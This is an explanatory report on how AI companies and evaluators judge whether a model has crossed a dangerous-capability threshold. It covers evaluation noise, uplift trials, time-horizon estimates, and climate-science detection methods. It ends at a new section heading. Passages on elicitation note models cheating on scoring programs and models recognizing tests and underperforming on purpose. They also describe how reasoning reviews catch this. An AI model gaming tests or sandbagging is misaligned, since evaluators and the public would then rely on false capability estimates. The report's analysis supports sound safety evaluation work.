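# How institutions can recognize that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

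## What capability thresholds are and why a crossing is hard to recognize

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a promised safety measure. The ability is usually dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or doing the research that leads to a stronger AI system. The promise, called a threshold commitment, has the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". AI companies began publishing these commitments in 2023, and lawmakers have since built on them.

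Strong safeguards cost money, slow down work and get in the way of legitimate users, so it makes sense to hold them back until a model needs them. Someone then has to recognize when that point arrives. OpenAI and Anthropic have each declared that a threshold was met, and neither could determine this from a measurement alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, declared Astra the company's first model to meet its highest threshold for hacking ability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared in a November 10 securities filing that it had met a threshold for the speed of AI progress, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had seen in current ones.

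### Where the commitments came from

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. That version defined capability levels and the protections each required, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed with its Preparedness Framework on December 18, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024.

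A few days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds beyond which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless reduced, and to assess whether its models had crossed or were approaching those thresholds. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

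The resulting policies are broadly similar but differ in what they specify. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of twelve companies. Eight include conditions for halting development, nine include rules on how often to test, and only seven cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in testing. As GovAI notes, such policies also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A vague threshold in a company's policy can therefore matter well outside that company.

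### What a crossing obliges a company to do

OpenAI has the simplest structure of the three. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model could contribute to "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
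| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the engineering of a biological threat when it has the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal alone |
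| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | The model is a superhuman research agent, or brings about a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs security controls during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough at that level, it must "halt further development". OpenAI may soon change these requirements. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.

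Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* is dated April 17, 2026. The company's summary page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists among the core protocols detecting that a model has reached such a level and preparing mitigation plans for when one does. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes early-warning evaluations and some protections that the company applies before a model reaches a critical level.

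Anthropic's arrangement is the most conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026 and covers four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and automated research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

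When a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and a published risk report that at least one outside party reviews. It commits to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, but it remains free to stop in others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

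### Four questions behind one finding

All of these obligations depend on a determination, an institution's formal finding that a threshold has or has not been met. To make one, the institution has to settle what the threshold means, what the evidence shows, how much certainty is required, and who decides. People often argue about all four at once, which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

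The wording of a threshold can make a crossing hard to recognize. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Counterfactual" means comparing what a novice could do with the model to what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021, but "meaningful" doesn't specify how large the difference must be. The High threshold for cybersecurity depends on "automating" attacks, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might boost human hackers enormously before it automates anything. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize".

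Even when a threshold is perfectly worded, it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Developers can't ask volunteers to build and release a pathogen, so evaluations (tests or studies of what a model can do) rely on proxies, which are measurable tasks that stand in for the real-world capability. A model's failure on a proxy is reassuring only if the task was no harder than the real one and the testers tried hard to get the model to perform well. Success can also be uninformative. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but could not find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. It instead relied on trends and a little information from Anthropic to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

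Whether an institution should declare a threshold crossed depends partly on how much certainty its rule requires. In November 2026 METR (2026) published its view of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A company that accepts this judgement would not declare a crossing if its rule is to do so when a crossing is more likely than not. Under a rule-out standard, which treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows that it is not, the same judgement may well oblige the company to act. The choice of rule is becoming more important as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI first said that it "cannot rule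 out" critical hacking ability in Astra, and only later said that the model had it.

The company that built a model mostly decides whether it has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, though in some cases the board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. Outsiders can disagree without changing the decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *We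 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies.

### Two ways to be wrong

An institution can declare a crossing that has not happened (a false alarm) or fail to declare one that has (a missed crossing).

| | The model has crossed the threshold | The model has not crossed it |
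|---|---|---|
| **The institution declares a crossing** | Correct: the safeguards arrive when due | False alarm: users and developers bear costs for nothing, and later warnings lose force |
| **The institution declares no crossing** | Missed crossing: a dangerous ability is in use without the promised safeguards | Correct: work goes on as before |

If an institution declares a crossing on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer crossings but raise more false alarms. Only better tests can reduce both errors.

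How probable a crossing must be before an institution declares it depends on how harmful each error would be. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed, M the harm from a missed crossing and F the harm from a false alarm. The expected harm is p × M from staying silent and (1 − p) × F from declaring, so declaring is better once p exceeds F / (F + M). If the two errors are equally harmful, that cutoff is one half. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it is one in ten.

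Nobody knows precisely how much harm a missed crossing (M) or a false alarm (F) would do. M is arguably much larger, because a company can lift an unnecessary safeguard but cannot recall a stolen model. But a false alarm at OpenAI's Critical level could also do significant harm, since it could mean halting development for no reason. Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the company, while a missed crossing may harm people who had no part in the decision. This gives the company a reason to set the bar for declaring a crossing higher than the public would.

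Experience does little to correct the balance either. If a company declares a crossing and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the danger may never have existed. A company that declares nothing and sees no disaster may have been right, or it may have missed a crossing that no one happened to exploit.

### A yes or no about something that grows by degrees

Some of the difficulty would remain even with excellent tests. Anthropic observed in 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew. It also wrote in its policy that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". If four successive models solved 52, 58, 63 and 69 of a hundred laboratory-planning problems, the scores would not show when help for a novice became "significant". Yet a safeguard is either required or not, and a promise to be somewhat more careful as models improve would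 be nearly impossible to check.

Laws often set limits on continuous quantities. A speed limit works because it is a number and police can measure speed accurately. Most capability thresholds are not defined by a number, and the methods for measuring capabilities are crude.

Smooth progress can also produce a rather abrupt change in a model's ability to complete a whole project. Suppose a harmful project has twenty steps, the model must get every one right, and its chances at each step are independent. At 90% reliability per step, it completes the project about 12% of the time. At 95% it does so about 36% of the time, and at 99% about 82%. Real projects allow second attempts, so these figures only illustrate how a modest gain on a test of single steps can hide a large gain in the ability that defines the threshold.

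Companies try to reduce the problem by acting early. OpenAI describes its High threshold for self-improvement as an earlier milestone, by which it should have made progress on the safeguards needed at the Critical threshold. Anthropic at first wanted a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still well below the threshold. It dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. An earlier threshold gives companies more time, but someone still has to determine when a model has crossed it.

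### The comparison with climate science

Climate scientists have spent decades developing explicit methods for three problems similar to those institutions face in recognizing an AI capability threshold. The first, detection, is telling a real change in the climate from the ordinary variation of the weather. The second, attribution, is working out how much of the change came from greenhouse gases and how much from the sun, volcanoes or other causes. The third is telling governments how confident scientists are, in words that mean the same thing to every reader. The corresponding questions for AI are whether a new model is a break from the trend, whether AI is what has sped up AI research, and what "unlikely" means in a safety report.

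The comparison with climate science has serious limits. Climate scientists had physical theory. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much warming extra carbon dioxide should cause, long before anyone could detect the effect in the records. No comparable theory predicts which abilities the next AI model will have. Thermometer records go back to the nineteenth century, while an AI test can become too easy within a few years. Many independent groups can observe the climate directly, but METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to see private data. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The climate changes over decades, whereas AI models can be updated within months. METR published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and by September 23 it was recording observations on Mythos 5.2.

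## What AI evaluations measure and how noisy they are

An evaluation measures how well a model does on a set of tasks, and someone must then argue from the result that the model has, or lacks, the ability a threshold describes. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. Testers use proxies for this comparison, from exam questions to laboratory trials with novices, but each leaves part of the argument unproved. Noise in the results is also often large enough to change whether a model appears to have crossed the threshold.

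### Knowledge questions and practical tasks

Written questions provide the cheapest evidence. A model must select every correct answer from a list in the Virology Capabilities Test, but only one in LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

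A high score shows that the model can answer questions framed by an expert. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. Written questions also leave out manual skills, such as keeping a culture sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. These tests were most useful while models still failed them, because a model that can't answer basic questions probably can't guide a beginner through a long project, provided the testers elicited its full ability.

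Longer practical tasks are closer to real work. The model uses software tools, works through many steps and produces a finished product. Success shows that the model can follow a plan to the end, but not that a person could carry out the physical part of the work.

Novices can also attempt both kinds of task, with or without a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study done entirely on computers, had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy work on written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Another 47 people, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, took on the longer tasks. They typically completed only one each, so the study produced few attempts at the kind of work that most resembles a real project.

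### Trials with and without the model

An uplift trial directly tests the comparison that defines the threshold. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the model caused it.

Earlier hands-on biology trials of this kind were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues report a trial with 153 participants, which the organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five benign tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading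 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The group without AI is a reasonable substitute for OpenAI's 2021 baseline, although the internet had more information on it in 2025 than in 2021. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
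|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption for the core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Completed the core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, but so few people finished that this is only weak evidence that the models made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

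Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with AI than without it. Those with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a registered result.

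Whether help of this size crosses the threshold depends on how much help counts as "meaningful". The combined estimate is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances, but the trial can't settle whether they raised them by half. The average could also hide a few people whom AI helped a great deal. Hong and colleagues found no such groups, but they could look only at cell culture because the other tasks had too few successes.

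Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, which makes it hard to infer that anyone could complete a real project. Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it could be. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the newest models in the trial, became available only four days before the end. Models have improved a great deal since then.

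Companies had to decide on safeguards without waiting for such trials. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. The Active Site result doesn't show that those precautions were unnecessary, because the trial had only a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

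Researchers can use the same method for thresholds on AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

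That figure shows what one model adds to another. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement uses a 2024 baseline, so the pilot would need a different comparison group to test directly whether a model has crossed it. Making one program faster is also a small part of research, which includes deciding what is worth doing.

### Sampling error

Test results can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error varies from one set of tasks to the next and shrinks as testers add tasks. Bias pushes results in the same direction every time, and adding similar tasks doesn't reduce it.

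The simplest random error is sampling error. Testers can't try every task that falls under a threshold, so they try a sample, and another sample would give another score. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of that share is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

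Suppose a company sets a trigger at 80% and a model solves 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 83%. That range includes 80%, so on this evidence the model has neither met the trigger nor clearly fallen short. With 200 tasks, the standard error would be half as large, and the same score would have an interval of about 64% to 76%, which excludes 80%.

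A company that ignores the interval and compares the score with the trigger will make both kinds of mistake. A model with a true success rate of 80% would solve fewer than 40 of the 50 tasks about 42% of the time, so the company would miss the crossing. A model with a true rate of 70% would solve at least 40 about 8% of the time and set off a false alarm.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, but test-makers often build several tasks around the same program, dataset or method. A model that can't use the program will fail every task that needs it, so testers learn little more from five such failures than from one.

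Let m be the number of tasks in each related group and ρ the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same. This correlation multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the 50 tasks come in ten groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the factor is √3, and the interval for a score of 70% widens to about 48% to 92%. The 50 tasks then provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

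### What happens when a test runs out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the next solves 99, the second could be slightly or vastly better, and some of the remaining failures may be due to faults in the test.

METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, have run into this problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

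The calculation fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

H is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the model has a one-half chance of success, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H.

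METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers run a model six times on each task. Repeating a task reduces the effect of luck on that task, but it can't replace a wider range of tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a second run added almost nothing for most of those tasks.

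Long tasks are especially scarce. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The commentary *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in one range of lengths that mattered a lot for the results. With 14 independent tasks and a 50% success rate, sampling error alone gives an interval of about 26 percentage points either way.

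The estimates became harder to interpret as models approached the top of the suite. METR (2026) published the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in a note on the method's limitations. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the interval for Opus 4.6 and warned against taking the central figure literally. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
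|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from its tasks, fits the curve to each one and measures how much the results vary. When a strong model fails only a few long tasks, some samples contain hardly any of its failures. The curves fitted to those samples reach 50% success far beyond the longest tasks, which is why the upper ends of the intervals are so high.

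If a company had set a trigger at 40 hours, or one working week, the evidence on Mythos Preview would neither confirm nor rule out a crossing. Its interval is proportionally narrower than that of Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy, because bootstrapping only reuses tasks already in the suite and can't measure how the model would do on harder ones. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

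METR has since extended its tests, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the longest tasks recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete take humans about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Paying experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, so METR has extended its tests to stronger models partly by accepting less certain measurements of difficulty.

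Tests of individual models have also become less extensive. METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks to assess Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. METR concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview.

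### Biases that more tasks don't remove

An error in the human completion times can affect every model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including random uncertainty about these times widened the intervals by 14%, whereas a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

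The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the line on the chart moves up but keeps its slope. This stability supports estimates of how fast models are improving, but it helps less in judging whether a model has reached a particular level, as a threshold requires. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would move the apparent date of a crossing by more than four months.

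It is unclear whether the human times are too long or too short. METR thinks they are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional doing similar work in their own job. That would make the models look better than they are. But the usual calculation counts only successful human attempts, which could make the times too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

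The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed (METR, 2026). Anyone who had set a trigger in hours using the old suite would have had to decide whether to move it.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose much as METR's method assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes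 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Contamination can also bias test results. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. The model may then recall a solution it couldn't have worked out. METR keeps some tasks private and uses only model providers that won't retain the data from them.

Keeping test tasks private doesn't stop companies from training models on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in the range it examined are hacking competitions or machine-learning exercises, areas where OpenAI has openly worked to improve its models. Whether this biases the result depends on the threshold. Training on hacking exercises may give a model real hacking ability, which a cybersecurity threshold should count. But the resulting score would be misleading as evidence that the model had become better at research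 in general.

Most automatic tests also favour tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a computer can check, but real work often has neither. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

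Judgement is particularly hard to test. METR's November results included a task in which models had to design new evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", whereas the best models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

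*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. It compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' own horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

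These ratios are probably unreliable, because Naam used a separate capability index to extrapolate METR's results and the companies' figures may include tasks that nobody could have completed. But even a much smaller gap would matter for a threshold such as OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, which compares a model with an engineer who helps every researcher. A model could pass a suite of well-defined programming tasks and still be much less useful to researchers than that engineer.

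### Getting a model's best performance

Other biases make models look weaker than they are. A model may fail because it had the wrong tools, too little computing time or badly written instructions. Testers try to remove these obstacles, a process called elicitation. They can never be sure they have found the best way to use a model, so they usually treat a score as a lower bound on its ability.

Before its main tests, METR tries a model on a small separate set of tasks. It chooses the software that will give the model tools and manage its work, then fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model's text limit was high enough for it to finish. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. People who want to misuse a model can take much longer, and may find techniques that didn't exist when the testers finished.

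A lower bound on a model's capability is more useful for showing that the model has crossed a threshold than for showing that it hasn't. If a model completes a dangerous project under fair conditions, better elicitation can't overturn that result. But if it fails, the testers have to argue that nobody else would get much better results from it, which becomes harder as the score gets closer to the threshold.

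How evaluators should elicit a model's capabilities also depends on what the threshold is about. Participants in the Active Site trial often failed to get accurate help, and those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. This matters for a threshold about novices, which has to account for people who use the model poorly. But novices learn, and companies make their products easier to use, so a test with ordinary novices only shows how much help they got at the time. A test by specialists gives a better idea of how much help the model could provide later.

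Cheating can make a score overstate what a model can do, so the score is no longer a lower bound on its ability. A model may pass by exploiting a fault in the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software and people to look for such runs, and reviewers correct the scores. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5 before its release, in which an automated review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating that would otherwise have counted as successes.

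### Models that recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model that has learned to recognize signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually neat problem, may behave differently when it sees them.

A test can still be informative when the model recognizes it as a test, because a model that solves a difficult problem has shown that it can. Recognition is a more obvious problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows rules when nobody seems to be watching. For a capability threshold, the main danger is underperformance, where a model could do the task but, for whatever reason, doesn't.

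More tests of the same kind would not reveal that a model is holding back. If it held back consistently, its scores would be consistent, and the interval around them would shrink as the number of tasks grew, so testers would become more confident in the wrong answer. They need different evidence, such as signs in the model's reasoning that it is holding back, or much better results after further training on similar tasks.

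When METR evaluated GPT-5, an automated review of the model's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. These checks depended on reasoning that people could read and honest information from the developer, neither of which a test score contains. METR warned that extending the approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

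## How climate science detects a change and attributes its cause

Even a reliable score doesn't show whether AI progress has changed pace or what caused the change. Climate scientists have been developing statistical methods for the same problem since the 1970s. Their data are noisy too, because temperatures rise and fall from year to year without any outside cause. They also can't rerun the twentieth century without greenhouse gases.

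### Detection and attribution are separate claims

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines detection and attribution in its glossary, *AR6 WGI Annex VII* (2021). Detection means showing that the climate has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without explaining why. The probability that the change arose by chance from internal variability, the fluctuations that the atmosphere and oceans produce by themselves, must be small, for example below 10%. Attribution means "evaluating the relative contributions of multiple causal factors" to a change or event, and assessing confidence in the result.

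The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) points out that detecting a change does not establish its cause. If a brighter sun had caused the warming, for example, scientists could have detected the warming correctly and still attributed it to something else. According to the report, unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments on the climate. Since nobody can run those, scientists try to show that a change matches the expected effect of the proposed causes and doesn't match plausible explanations that leave out important causes.

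Detecting a change and attributing it to a cause require different knowledge, as the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2022) explains in *Watching the detections*. To detect a change, scientists need to know how the climate would have varied without the cause they are studying. To attribute the change, they also need to know what effect that cause would have had.

*Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) says that researchers usually look for a systematic change first and then try to attribute it. This keeps them from inventing explanations for noise. But Schmidt argues that attribution can come first. In hindsight, human influence on global temperature emerged from natural variation in the early 1980s, whereas simulations with and without that influence differ from about 1920 onward. Because researchers can run each simulation many times and average out the random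 variation, they can attribute part of the temperature trend to people for roughly 60 years before anyone could have detected their influence in the observations.

Suppose a cause adds 0.02 °C a year, and temperatures vary naturally with a standard deviation of 0.15 °C. The added warming takes 15 years to reach twice the standard deviation, one of the levels the IPCC mentions for saying that a signal has emerged. The cause was at work from the first year, so failing to detect an effect early on is weak evidence that there isn't one. Detecting a change is also different from finding that it has crossed a limit. Scientists detected global warming long before they had to ask whether it had passed 1.5 °C.

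### How fingerprinting works

The global average temperature can rise for many reasons, but different causes affect different places, heights and periods. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Climate scientists call the pattern expected from a cause its fingerprint, and they search observations for it.

Klaus Hasselmann proposed the fingerprint approach in 1979. *Optimal Fingerprints for the Detection of Time-dependent Climate Change* (Hasselmann, 1993) gives the weights that make a signal stand out most clearly from the noise. The expected pattern is multiplied by the inverse of the natural variability, so that steady measurements count for more than erratic ones. *Detecting greenhouse-gas-induced climate change with an optimal fingerprint method* (Hegerl, von Storch and colleagues, 1996) applies the approach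 to temperatures near the Earth's surface, combining observations, information about natural variability and a "guess pattern" for the human effect.

*Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) is a recent example that covers 1951 to 2020. Li and Li took their expected patterns from climate models run with only some causes switched on. For natural causes, such as volcanoes and the sun, they averaged 40 runs. For the human pattern, they added the average effect of greenhouse gases to that of aerosols (fine airborne particles that mostly cool the climate), using 43 runs of each. This assumes that the effects simply add up.

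They then put the temperature record into the same form. For North America, they used 48 areas and 13 five-year periods, which gives 624 measurements.

To estimate natural variability, researchers use control runs, in which nothing outside the climate system pushes it to change. Li and Li cut 29 control runs into 151 samples of 70 years each. From these they had to estimate how much each measurement varies and how closely each pair varies together. North America alone has about 195,000 such quantities, far too many to estimate reliably from 151 samples, so statisticians have to make simplifying assumptions.

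A regression brings these materials together:

y = Xb + e

Here y is the list of observations, each column of X is the expected pattern for one cause, and e is natural variability. The scaling factors, b, are the amounts by which researchers must multiply the expected patterns to match the observations best. If C is the table of variances and covariances for e, the estimate of b is:

b = (X′C⁻¹X)⁻¹X′C⁻¹y

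X′ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Using C⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy measurements and accounts for correlations between measurements. The variance of the estimate is (X′C⁻¹X)⁻¹, which researchers use to calculate an interval for each scaling factor.

If the interval lies above 0, researchers have detected the pattern in the observations. If it also includes 1, the size of the observed effect is consistent with the models' predictions. The IPCC interprets its own regressions this way.

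This formula treats the expected patterns as exact, but they are averages of a few dozen model runs, so they are noisy too. Ignoring that noise biases the scaling factors towards zero, so the real climate can appear to respond less strongly than the models even when the models are right. In 2003 Myles Allen and Peter Stott showed how to use a method called total least squares to allow for noise in both the patterns and the observations. According to *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025), the field has since moved towards this method.

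### An example with two regions

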